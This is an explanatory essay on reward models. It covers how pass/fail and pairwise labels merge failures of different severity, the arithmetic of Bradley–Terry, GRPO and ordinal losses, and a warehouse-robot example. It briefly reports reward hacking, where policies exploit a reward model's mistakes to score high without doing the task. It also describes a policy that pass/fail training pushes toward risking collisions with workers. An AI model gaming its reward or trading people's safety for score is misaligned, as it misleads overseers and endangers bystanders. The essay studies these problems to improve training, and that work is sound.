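# What reward models lose when different failures share one bad label

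## How a reward model learns from labels and steers a policy

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores behaviour as a stand-in for human judgement. People (or programs) label examples of behaviour as good or bad, and the reward model learns to predict those labels. Developers then use its scores to train another AI system, the policy, which acts by answering questions, writing code or controlling a robot. Training adjusts the policy so that it gets higher scores. A run is one complete attempt by a policy, such as an answer, a program or a robot's execution of a task.

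Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to judge in full. A reward model lets people judge only a small sample. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair. A reward model learned from these choices and scored everything else. Feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions was enough, and about an hour of human time taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write a reward for by hand.

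Language models are trained in the same loop, which Lambert (2026) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights slightly in response, often over thousands of batches. Because the labels come first, any information they leave out is missing from every later step unless it enters another way. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, choices about preference data "determine which distinctions the reward model can learn."

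### Six ways to deliver a box

Take a warehouse robot that must put a box in a given slot on a rack. Here are six things that can happen.

| Outcome | What happened | Box in the right slot at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean delivery | The robot delivers on time and endangers nobody | Yes |
| Slow delivery | The robot delivers, but takes three times too long | Yes |
| Near success | The robot puts the box one slot off | No |
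| Near accident | The robot delivers, but passes a hand's breadth from a worker | Yes |
| Collision | The robot hits a worker and stops with the box still on board | No |
| Closed-area drive | The robot takes a route through a closed area, nothing happens, and it delivers | Yes |

The phrase "near miss" can be misleading here because it has two very different meanings. Safety engineers use it for something that was almost an accident, while some machine-learning papers use it for an attempt that almost succeeded.

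The cheapest way to label these runs is to point a camera at the rack and check the slot at the end of each run. This gives an outcome label, which covers only the final result. It marks four of the six runs as good, including the one in which somebody was nearly hit and the one that entered an off-limits area. The two bad runs are the one with the misplaced box and the one in which a worker was injured.

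The problem with the drive through the closed area also arises with text. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a reward model, which they called a verifier, on grade-school mathematics. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a language model and marked a solution correct if its final answer was correct. They noted that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning and are still marked correct.

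### Two different labels, both called binary

A pass/fail label marks a single run as good or bad. A pairwise preference records which of two runs is better, but not by how much or why. Papers call both binary, but they lead to different reward models.

With pass/fail labels, the reward model outputs a probability $p$ that the run is good. Write $y=1$ for a run with a good label and $y=0$ for a run with a bad one. Training then adjusts the model to minimise the cross-entropy loss:

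$$L = -\big[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

If the model gives a run $p = 0.9$, the loss is 0.11 when the label is good and 2.30 when it is bad. A bad label therefore makes training lower $p$ sharply. The formula uses only $y$ and $p$, so a misplaced box and a collision, both with $y=0$, have the same target of zero. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier works this way. They used it by sampling 100 solutions to each new problem and returning the one with the highest score.

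With pairs, there is no target for any single run. The usual approach is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every run a score $r$ and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores the clean delivery at 2.0 and the box one slot off at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a judge will prefer the clean delivery 82% of the time. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice. If the judge prefers the clean delivery, the loss is 0.20 and training changes the scores little. If the judge picks the misplaced box, the loss is 1.70 and training moves the two scores towards each other. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap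 in Elo points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. They also assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance that the person picks the higher-scored option never rises above 95%, however wide the gap.

Adding 10 to both scores leaves the difference at 1.5 and the prediction at 82%. Only differences matter in this model, as Lambert points out, so the scores have no natural zero. A reward model trained on pairs can learn that one collision was worse than another, but it can't learn from the pairs that both were unacceptable. A model trained on pass/fail labels can learn that both runs were bad, but the labels don't record which was worse.

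A comparison label also doesn't record how much better the winner is. Any sane judge prefers a clean delivery to either a misplaced box or a collision, so those two comparisons produce identical labels. The Bradley–Terry model can infer the size of a gap from how often judges disagree, or from chains of comparisons through other runs, but someone has to collect those comparisons, including ones between two failures. Lambert describes a practice in which developers build pairs from pass/fail labels, always with a correct answer as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser, so the loss is pairwise but no pair contains two bad runs.

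For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used both kinds of label. It trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses and another for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses marked "safe" or "unsafe". A language model judged each helpfulness pair four times, with the order of the responses shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only pairs in which the two responses' average scores differed by more than 1.

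### Rewards that come from somewhere else

Much current training does not use a learned reward model. For mathematics and code, a program can instead compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. DeepSeek used such rewards for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1*. It avoided learned reward models there because it had found that, in long training runs, the policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes and score high without doing the task well, a problem known as reward hacking.

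For tasks that no program can check, developers increasingly use a judge model, which is a language model that reads the run and grades it. The judge often grades against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a set-up in which the judge gives a yes or no on each criterion, and the verdicts, weighted by criterion, are combined into a single number. Lambert reports that judge models tend to trail trained reward models on the benchmarks for this job. Even so, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek dropped conventional scalar reward models altogether in this round of training, and that for hard-to-check tasks the policy itself acts as the judge, guided by rubrics.

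The question of merged failures remains. Checking an answer by program makes verification simpler, but as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes, it does not settle what to reward or by how much. A test suite that returns 0 for any failed test gives the same score to a program with an off-by-one error and a program that wiped the disk. A rubric can separate the two if its writer anticipated that a program might wipe the disk.

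### From a score to an update

A score affects the policy only when training uses it to change the policy's weights. Policy gradient methods, the family that Lambert covers, work out which change to the weights would make the policy's behaviour more likely, then multiply that change by a number. The behaviour becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. The number could be the raw reward, but that gives noisy updates, so most methods use the advantage, which is how much better the run scored than the policy's usual or neighbouring runs.

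One way to estimate what is usual is to train another model, a value function, to predict how much reward is still to come from any given moment. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence did this in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* with real robot arms that learned to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. Each run got one label, success or failure. The reward was minus 1 for every time step, then 0 at the end of a success or a large fixed penalty at the end of a failure. A slow success therefore earned less than a quick one despite having the same label, while all failures got the same final penalty. In the espresso task, success meant finishing within 200 seconds without a critical mistake such as spilling the coffee, so a spill and a clean run of 210 seconds both counted as failures.

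The advantage of an action is the reward over the next stretch, plus the reward predicted from the end of that stretch, minus the reward predicted from its start. It roughly measures whether the robot got closer to success than expected. Even with a coarse label, the method more than doubled throughput on some of the hardest tasks and cut the failure rate by about half.

Language-model developers often do without the value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which compares a run with its siblings. The policy attempts the same task $G$ times, each attempt gets a reward $r_i$, and the advantage of attempt $i$ is

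$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training scores each response in a group, subtracts the group's mean score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16.

When rewards are all 0 or 1 and $k$ of $N$ runs succeed, the mean reward is $k/N$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(k/N)(1-k/N)}$, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out. If four of eight runs succeed, each success gets a normalized reward of +1 and each failure gets −1. If seven succeed, the one failure gets −2.65. If only one succeeds, it gets +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. The penalty for a failure therefore depends on how many of the other runs succeed, and not on anything about the failure itself. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so none of the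 failures is penalized.

Some developers leave out the division because it gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly every run succeeds or nearly every run fails. Lambert notes that leaving it out makes a rare success on a hard task count for less. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* reports a reduction of nearly a factor of three when only one run in a group of eight succeeds.

When GRPO works from one reward per run, every token (a word or fragment of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a good step or a bad one. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of a chess-playing robot, tried a similar method that marks every frame of a successful run as positive and every frame of a failed run as negative. The policy takes the mark as an extra input, so the researchers could ask it for either kind of behaviour. It succeeded 30% of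 the time when asked for positive behaviour, 26% with no mark and 24% when asked for negative behaviour. The mark therefore carried some information, but by the end of training none of the variants that used such marks beat plain imitation of the training examples, which reached 32%.

In the warehouse example, suppose the six outcomes form one GRPO group and the rack camera supplies the rewards. Four runs get 1 and two get 0, so the mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47. The clean delivery, the slow delivery, the near accident and the closed-area drive each get an advantage of +0.71, while the box one slot off and the collision each get −1.41. Training therefore reinforces passing a hand's breadth from a worker with the same weight as delivering cleanly, and discourages misplacing a box with the same weight as hitting someone.

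## What a single bad label can and cannot carry

The case that merging failures under one bad label does damage rests on four claims:

1. Failures differ in cost.
2. The label does not carry the difference.
3. The reward model cannot get the difference from anywhere else.
4. Policy training acts on the resulting indifference.

The case needs all four. Each of them fails for some tasks, and for those tasks a single bad label may be enough.

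### Failures differ in cost

Some failures are plainly worse than others in a warehouse, but not in a mathematics competition, where an answer that is off by one earns the same zero as an answer that is off by a million, and neither hurts anybody. People can also label differences that aren't there. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models can distinguish good responses from bad ones well and still score equally good responses differently, partly because they have learned annotators' biases along with their judgements. A finer scale for failures could pick up similar noise.

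When some failures do more harm than others, it helps to separate severity (how much harm a failure causes or risks) from failure kind (how the run went wrong). *Robometer* (2026), which presents a general-purpose reward model for robots, sorts failures by kind. Irreversible failures include drops and spills. In insufficient-progress failures the robot stalls, oscillates or stops early, and in semantic failures it does something physically sensible that violates the instruction. Failures of the same kind can differ widely in severity, as when a robot drops a sponge or a pan of hot oil. Putting a box one slot off might waste a few minutes if it holds printer paper, but it might kill someone if it holds medicine and a nurse trusts the slot number.

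*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes two failures by real robots. One robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting the bowl, but it hit the bowl with the lid. Another poured nuts from a cup and spilled some beside the plate. All three reward models tested gave the first robot high scores, and two of them kept raising the second robot's score while the nuts spilled. A label for the kind of error (contact, spill) would mark both runs as faulty, but someone would still have to decide that hitting a bowl matters less than hitting a person.

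Datasets often record one of these things without the other. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge computer-operating agents, tags its failed runs by type of error, and reasoning-and-planning errors appear in 86% of those runs. Its human grades for efficiency and alignment cover only the 440 successful runs.

For the warehouse, the two columns on the right have to come from somewhere other than the rack camera:

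| Outcome | Camera's label | What went wrong | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow delivery | Good | Too slow | Low |
| Near success | Bad | Wrong slot | Low |
| Near accident | Good | Too close to a person | No harm this time, but high risk |
| Collision | Bad | Hit a person | High |
| Closed-area drive | Good | Broke a rule | Depends on why the area is closed |

The drive through the closed area is hard to label even with good video, because it looks like any other delivery. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) treats the supervision each kind of failure needs as an open question. One of its candidates is a separate label for broken constraints that can't be seen in the robot's motion.

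"Near miss" can mean a near success, which has a bad label here, or a near accident, which has a good one. A developer who treats both as near misses and scores each at 0.5 teaches the reward model that putting a box one slot off is as good as almost running someone over. Avoiding this requires asking separately how close the robot came to finishing the task and how close it came to hurting someone.

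### The label does not carry the difference

Let $q$ be the fraction of good labels among runs that look the same to the reward model. Replacing $y$ with $q$ in the cross-entropy loss gives the average loss over these runs, and setting its derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives $p = q$. A well-fitted model therefore outputs the probability that the run is good. For a run that has clearly failed, this probability is zero, whatever the failure was.

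Reward models give different failures different scores, but the differences mostly reflect how easily the model could mistake each run for a success. *CriticHack* (2026) reports the scores that Robometer assigned to 20,992 robot runs. Successes averaged 0.651, runs in which the robot handled the wrong object averaged 0.701, and all other failures averaged 0.137. Robometer learns from comparisons between runs, so it isn't a pure pass/fail model, but we would expect this pattern when a failure looks like a success. A robot that smoothly fetches the wrong spoon looks much like one that smoothly fetches the wrong medicine, so the scores may not separate a minor mistake from a dangerous one.

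To see how sharing one bad label can affect the choice between two policies, suppose a misplaced box in a warehouse does 2 units of harm and a collision does 50.

| Policy | Failures | Average pass/fail reward | Expected cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% of runs, all one slot off | 0.90 | 0.10 × 2 = 0.2 |
| Q | 8% of runs, all collisions | 0.92 | 0.08 × 50 = 4.0 |

Pass/fail reward ranks Q above P even though Q costs twenty times as much. That ranking would be right only if a collision cost less than 1.25 times as much as a misplaced box. With costs unchanged, Q would be cheaper than P only if it had collisions in fewer than 0.4% of runs.

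Pairs built from pass/fail labels lose the same information. If 40% of runs fail and a developer draws pairs at random, 48% of the pairs contain one success and one failure, 36% contain two successes, and 16% (0.4 × 0.4) contain two failures. The pairs with two failures don't show which failure is worse, because both runs have the same label. On a hard task where 80% of runs fail, these pairs make up 64% of the total.

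A model can still learn from pairs of wrong answers. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, discarded every correct answer and asked language models which of two wrong answers was less wrong. If the shortest path through a network has length 5, for example, an answer of 8 is less wrong than an answer of 11. The best methods agreed with measures like this up to 70.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but simply asking a model to compare two answers often did no better than chance. The researchers then trained a small Llama model on about 4,000 pairs of wrong answers. Its remaining errors became up to 9.0% less wrong, and up to 7.0% of its answers became correct, even though this training included no correct answers.

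### What comparisons keep and what they lose

If a person compares the collision with the misplaced box directly, the comparison shows which failure is worse but not by how much. If a clean delivery scores 0, a misplaced box −2 and a collision −50, an error-free judge will produce exactly the same comparisons as it would if the collision scored −2.1. Yet P is the better policy when a collision scores −50, and Q is better when it scores −2.1 (0.08 × 2.1 is 0.168, which is less than 0.2).

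Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much of a reward function each type of data can determine, given unlimited data. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of outcomes. Comparisons with errors can also reveal how far apart the outcomes are in reward, if the errors follow the exact formula that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. For many purposes the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because every reward function that fits the data leads to the same best policy. Skalse and colleagues single out error-free comparisons as an exception. When outcomes depend partly on chance, a policy is a gamble, and the order of outcomes isn't enough to rank gambles such as P and Q.

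There are good reasons to doubt that judges' mistakes fill the gap in practice. Nearly every judge will prefer a text without an obvious spelling error to the same text with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are close to 100% in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements the same size. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give this example in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* and add that real datasets usually contain a single comparison for each pair of responses, which is too few to estimate a frequency.

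*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) assumes that labels on any scale average out to the share of people who prefer one response to the other. Under that assumption, it proves that two-way labels and finer labels give the same loss when data are unlimited, so finer labels save data without changing the target. This result supports plain comparisons only as a way to learn that share. Under the paper's suggested guideline for annotators, "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. Practically everyone prefers a clean delivery to either failure, so the clean delivery gets the top label in both comparisons.

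Whitfill and Slocum's main result is an impossibility theorem, which states that no algorithm that sees only comparisons between two responses can always pick the model that the developer would most prefer. They call these comparisons "ordinal", and the theorem does not cover grades such as 1 to 5. The proof uses two models that differ on just two prompts. Model A gives the better answer to a medical question, and model B gives the better answer to a question of style. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about medicine and the other about style. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm has to return the same model to both developers, and it is the wrong model for one of them.

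The theorem assumes that the developer has a single, consistent ranking of models, so it doesn't depend on people disagreeing. It also holds the algorithm to a demanding standard, since the algorithm must choose from a limited set of models and be right for every possible set and ranking. If one available model gives the best answer to both prompts, comparisons are enough to find it. The theorem matters in practice if training has to trade one prompt against another, and Whitfill and Slocum give some evidence that it does. They followed 100 held-out comparisons through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the comparisons ended higher than it began.

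As a remedy, researchers asked five labellers how much money they would hypothetically pay to swap the worse response for the better one, and collected more than 25,000 answers. The labellers reported that the question added 6–10% to the time per example. A model trained on these amounts favoured the response people preferred 51.6% of the time, about the same as the 51.1% for a model trained on plain comparisons. Weighting each case by its stated value widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. On style, the new model did worse, with 55.6% against 66.7%. This is roughly the trade-off one would hope for, but the exact figures deserve some caution because there were only five labellers, who agreed with each other only about 67% of the time in a separate check.

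Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) reach a similar conclusion from voting theory in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. Standard training on comparisons behaves like an election in which candidates earn points for their rank on each ballot. In their example with three queries, one strategy wins on two queries and comes last on the third, while another comes second on all three. The first strategy earns more points, but the second can have the higher total value if it loses narrowly on the first two queries and avoids a very bad result on the third. They prove that a model trained on unlimited, error-free comparisons can still fall far short of the best that training could have achieved.

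Their theory also suggests that a small number of judgements about how much better or worse a response is would keep the shortfall within a constant factor. The number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Labellers could make these judgements by flagging especially poor responses. In the warehouse, they would only need to add an extra mark to the collisions.

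Comparisons can also show how much worse one failure is than another if people compare gambles or preferences instead of two finished runs. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between gambles determine the reward function except for its scale and a few changes that make no practical difference. For example, a warehouse manager could choose between a box that is certain to end up one slot off and a delivery with some small chance of a collision. If the manager's choice switches when that chance reaches 4%, the manager considers a collision 25 times as bad as the misplaced box. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proposes asking which of two preferences is stronger, even when they concern different prompts. Training then uses the score gap in the weaker preference as a minimum for the gap in the stronger one.

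### What the reward model might learn from elsewhere

A reward model usually starts as a language model or a vision-language model, pretrained on huge amounts of text and images. Plenty of that text presents injuring a person as worse than misfiling a box. Perhaps the bad label only has to identify a failure, because the model has already learned from pretraining how serious different failures are.

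There is decent evidence that merged labels don't erase distinctions inside a network. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of a standard image set into five pairs and trained a network on the five merged labels. A clustering program could still recover the original ten classes from the network's internal representations. Large language models also show some sensitivity to severity. *ManagerBench* (2025) makes models choose between an operational goal and avoiding harm. The models avoided harm more often in scenarios that people rated as more harmful, though many scored poorly even there.

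A policy, however, learns from the reward model's output, and pass/fail training doesn't require that output to reflect those internal distinctions. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) explains how coarse labels let a network take shortcuts. For example, a network can classify most images of cats and dogs correctly from the shape of the ears and never learn the rarer features. Similarly, a reward model for the warehouse could predict all of the camera's labels correctly from the slot alone, so training would not require it to learn anything about the worker.

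Radiology datasets often put quite different cases under one diagnosis, and a good average can conceal poor performance on some of them. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that looked for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The model's overall AUC was 0.87. (AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A radiologist divided the positive test cases into patients with a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, and patients without one. The AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without.

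The patients without a drain need the diagnosis most, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually benign. They made up only 20% of the positive cases, so they had little effect on the average. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification. They note that serious disease is generally rarer than mild disease, so the cases an average hides may well be the ones that matter most. A hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 had a sensitivity of 98.1% overall but 90.0% for subtle fractures. The analogy with reward models isn't exact, because these classifiers only had to detect disease, not rank cases by danger. But collisions are also much rarer than misplaced boxes, and a reward model could miss many of them without much effect on its overall accuracy.

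Clustering also helped here, but only partly. On the chest X-rays, it produced one group with many errors, in which 17% of cases had drains, and one with few errors, in which 84% did. It found no such clean split on X-rays of bones and joints. So the information may be recoverable, but somebody has to suspect that it is there and check what the clusters mean. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that methods for protecting the worst-served group still generally require at least rough knowledge of what the groups are.

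Recent reward models give little reason to rely on pretraining alone. GPT-5, prompted to judge the video, was one of the two models that kept rewarding the robot while it spilled nuts. *FLORA* (2026) tested the much newer GPT-6 Astra on robot video. GPT-6 Astra ranked unfamiliar runs best, scoring 82.3 against 72.0 for FLORA's own specialised reward model, but it detected none of the moments of failure. The specialised model detected 53.3% of them, but it also marked about 11% of normal moments as failures. For text, *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) tested whether models can rank safety violations by severity. Its own model did best by a wide margin, and removing parts of the training showed that most of the gain came from added data about severity. The test pairs came from the same procedure as that data, so the margin probably overstates the method's advantage.

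A little extra labelling can be enough. *Learning from Indirect Observations* (2019) proves that coarse labels alone cannot identify the finer classes within them without further assumptions. In its experiments, however, adding a small number of fine labels to the coarse ones gave accuracy comparable to using a large number of fine labels. Together with Yang and colleagues' result, this suggests that a reward model may already separate collisions from misplaced boxes internally and need only a few labelled collisions to learn that the difference matters.

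### What policy training does with equal scores

Scoring all failures alike may not harm the policy. When only success matters and a program can check for it, a pass/fail reward captures the goal exactly. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of *DeepSeek-R1*, with equally weighted rewards for correct answers and for following the required format. The correctness reward treated all wrong answers alike, yet the model became a strong reasoner and learned on its own to spend more time thinking.

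Human feedback richer than a pass/fail reward might make a reasoning model worse. Zhao and colleagues took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one in which the model corrected itself along the way and one in which it went straight to the result. They then asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between the answers as a human annotator would, and it chose the direct one in a substantial majority of cases. Training on such preferences would discourage self-correction, which reasoning models rely on. A pass/fail reward wouldn't, because it gives both answers full marks. But pass/fail rewards fit the goal less well when a model may decline to answer, because a confident error and an admission of ignorance both score zero.

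In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) explain more generally why giving different failures the same score is often harmless. In policy gradient training, an output whose reward is below the policy's average tends to become less likely. The size of the shortfall affects the speed of this change but not its direction. If a policy already succeeds most of the time, misplaced boxes and collisions both score below average, so training makes both less likely. The proofs cover a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients, but experiments with real language models broadly support the conclusion.

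Shang and colleagues also show that partial credit can delay progress towards the best output for an arbitrarily long time, because a mediocre output that the policy produces often can become even more likely. In their experiments, rewarding partly correct answers could hurt when the policy began with a much higher chance of giving a partly correct answer than a fully correct one.

Severity labels can cause a related problem in the warehouse. Suppose a GRPO group has six clean deliveries, one misplaced box and one collision. With pass/fail rewards, each clean delivery gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. If each reward is instead minus the cost, the rewards are 0 for a clean delivery, −2 for the misplaced box and −50 for the collision. The mean falls to −6.5 and the standard deviation rises to 16.5. The collision gets an advantage of −2.64, as it should. But the misplaced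 box gets +0.27 because the collision pulls the mean well below −2, so training would reinforce misplacing boxes.

Merging causes a different problem on tasks that the policy can't yet do. If every run in a group gets the same bad label, the policy learns nothing from the group, even if some of the runs nearly succeeded. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes this problem in training a model to find the faulty steps in an agent's work. On failed runs, the main reward stayed at zero until the model had caught at least one real mistake. The fix was to give 30% of the reward for correctly judging whether the run as a whole had succeeded, which the model could learn first.

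Rare failures are a further problem that better labels don't solve. Shang and colleagues prove that a wrong reward hardly affects training if the output is improbable enough, and the larger the error in the reward, the more improbable the output must be. If a robot hits someone once in a thousand runs, only about one in 63 groups of 16 runs will contain a collision, so even a perfect severity label would rarely affect the policy.

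Giving different failures the same label does damage when a policy can reduce one kind of failure by risking another. Suppose a robot following policy P could place boxes more accurately with more time at the rack, and could gain that time by driving closer to people, as policy Q does. Every small step from P towards Q raises the success rate, so pass/fail training reinforces it. A policy that never failed would have no such trade to make, but one that succeeds 90% of the time can still gain reward by swapping ten misplaced boxes for eight collisions.

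## How bad the failure is: ordinal labels

An ordinal label is a judge's rating of one run, or of how much better one run is than another, on an ordered scale with more than two levels.

### Comparisons with a degree

Some developers collect graded comparisons and then discard most of the grades. Annotators for Meta's Llama 3 marked the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta then treated the top two levels as the same and discarded the pairs in the other two, as Liu and colleagues point out.

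*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use the grades instead, each of which changes the Bradley–Terry loss. Here $\Delta$ is the score of the preferred run minus the score of the other run. In the table's example, $\Delta$ is 2 and the annotator chose the top level, "much better". The last column shows how strongly training then widens the gap, measured as minus the slope of the loss.

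| Loss | Formula for "much better" | Loss at $\Delta = 2$ | Push to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(\Delta - 3)$ | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| Scaled | $-3\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.381 | 0.36 |
| Soft label | $-0.95\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.05\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ | 0.227 | 0.07 |

The margin loss comes from Llama 2, which tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four levels of preference. The paper on HelpSteer2, a dataset of graded human judgements, multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1. Soft labels turn each grade into a probability that the winner really is better, such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 or 0.65.

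The soft label gives a higher loss than the plain method but a weaker push, because the model already predicts an 88% chance that the winner is better, close to the label's 95%. The gap stops growing at 2.94, where the prediction reaches 95%. If the annotator had chosen "slightly better", with a target of 75%, training would narrow the gap towards 1.10. The margin and scaled losses never narrow a gap that favours the winner. They widen it faster when the preference is stronger, but a wider gap still lowers the loss for a pair labelled "slightly better". This is a drawback for representing severity, because a reward model needs a small gap between a clean delivery and a misplaced box as much as a large one between a clean delivery and a collision.

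All three methods also depend on hand-picked numbers. The labels don't show whether "much better" should get a margin of 3 or 10.

### Learning the thresholds from the labels

Afsharrad and colleagues replace the hand-picked numbers with an ordered logit, a standard statistical model for answers on an ordered scale. It assumes that an annotator perceives the gap $\Delta$ plus some random error, and then picks a level according to where the perceived gap falls among a set of thresholds $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$. If the error follows a logistic distribution, the chance of picking level $k$ or higher is $\sigma(\Delta - \zeta_k)$. The chance of picking exactly level $k$ is therefore

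$$P(\text{level} = k) = \sigma(\Delta - \zeta_k) - \sigma(\Delta - \zeta_{k+1})$$

The top level has no upper threshold, so its second term is zero. Mirrored thresholds below zero cover cases where the other run is better, and the interval between $-\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_1$ represents a tie. The loss is the negative log probability of the level the annotator chose. Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together.

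Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the gap is 2. The model gives a 27% chance of "much better", 35% of "better", 20% of "slightly better", 11% of a tie and 8% of a preference for the other run. If the annotator chose "much better", the loss is $-\log 0.269$, or 1.313, the same as the margin loss, because at the top level the ordered logit is the margin loss with a learned threshold in place of the hand-picked margin. The two losses differ at lower levels. "Better" is most probable at a gap of 2.25, halfway between its two thresholds, so training on that label narrows any wider gap.

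If the model puts every training pair in the right interval, doubling all the rewards and thresholds always lowers the loss, so both can grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by penalizing the squared thresholds.

They trained reward models from three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, which both have seven levels of preference. In one comparison, they tested an ordered-logit model and a plain Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores a good answer above a bad one. The ordered-logit model got 282 pairs wrong, 35% fewer than the plain model's 433. The plain model sometimes scored the worse answer as much as 20 points higher, while the ordered-logit model never did so by more than 2.5 points.

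The drop from 20 to 2.5 is less impressive than it looks because the two models' points aren't the same size. The penalty on thresholds also holds down the scale of the rewards, and the plain model has no such penalty. A fair comparison would first divide each model's errors by its typical gap. The reduction in the number of errors doesn't need this correction, because scale doesn't affect how two answers rank.

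The advantage over the margin, scaled and soft-label losses is smaller. Across two benchmarks, two datasets and three language models, the symmetric ordered logit had the best average in seven of twelve cases. Each result comes from a single random seed. In another experiment, the researchers randomly shifted some of the training labels up or down by one level. The RewardBench average was 0.843 with clean labels, 0.808 with 75% of the labels shifted and 0.846 with all of them shifted. More noise shouldn't help, so the rise is probably due to chance, and differences of three or four points between methods may mean little. The experiment also suggests that RewardBench hardly measures what the finer grades add, since the model scored about as well when every training label was off by one level.

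Predicting how strong a preference is provides a more relevant test for severity. On HelpSteer3 validation data, the ordered-logit model predicted the exact level for about 55% of pairs and came within one level for about 85%. On the HelpSteer2 test set, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to models they had already trained with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. The best of these predicted the exact level 16.1% of the time, barely better than the one in seven expected from random guessing. The grades therefore have to shape the rewards during training.

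### Why finer grades need fewer examples

Finer grades can also reduce the number of labels needed, because they lower variance. Liu and colleagues again assume that labels on any scale average out to the share of people who prefer a response.

Suppose 80% of people prefer response A. With two-way labels, an annotator gives a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2, so the average is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16. If ties are allowed and count as 0.5, annotators can produce the same average by giving a 1 with probability 0.6 and a tie with probability 0.4. The variance then falls to 0.06, and estimating the average with the same precision would take 2.7 times fewer labels. If there were a level at exactly 0.8, every annotator could choose it and the variance would be zero. Liu and colleagues generalize this by proving that, under their assumption, finer labels never increase, and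 usually reduce, a standard measure of how easily a model can fit noise.

Their experiment used language models with 1 and 2 billion parameters and simulated labels, based on a much larger reward model's estimates of the share of people who would prefer each response. On RewardBench, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 76.7% with two-way labels to 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. The larger model's accuracy rose from 82.4% with two-way labels to 85.8% with either three or five levels. Adding the third level produced most of the smaller model's gain and all of the larger model's.

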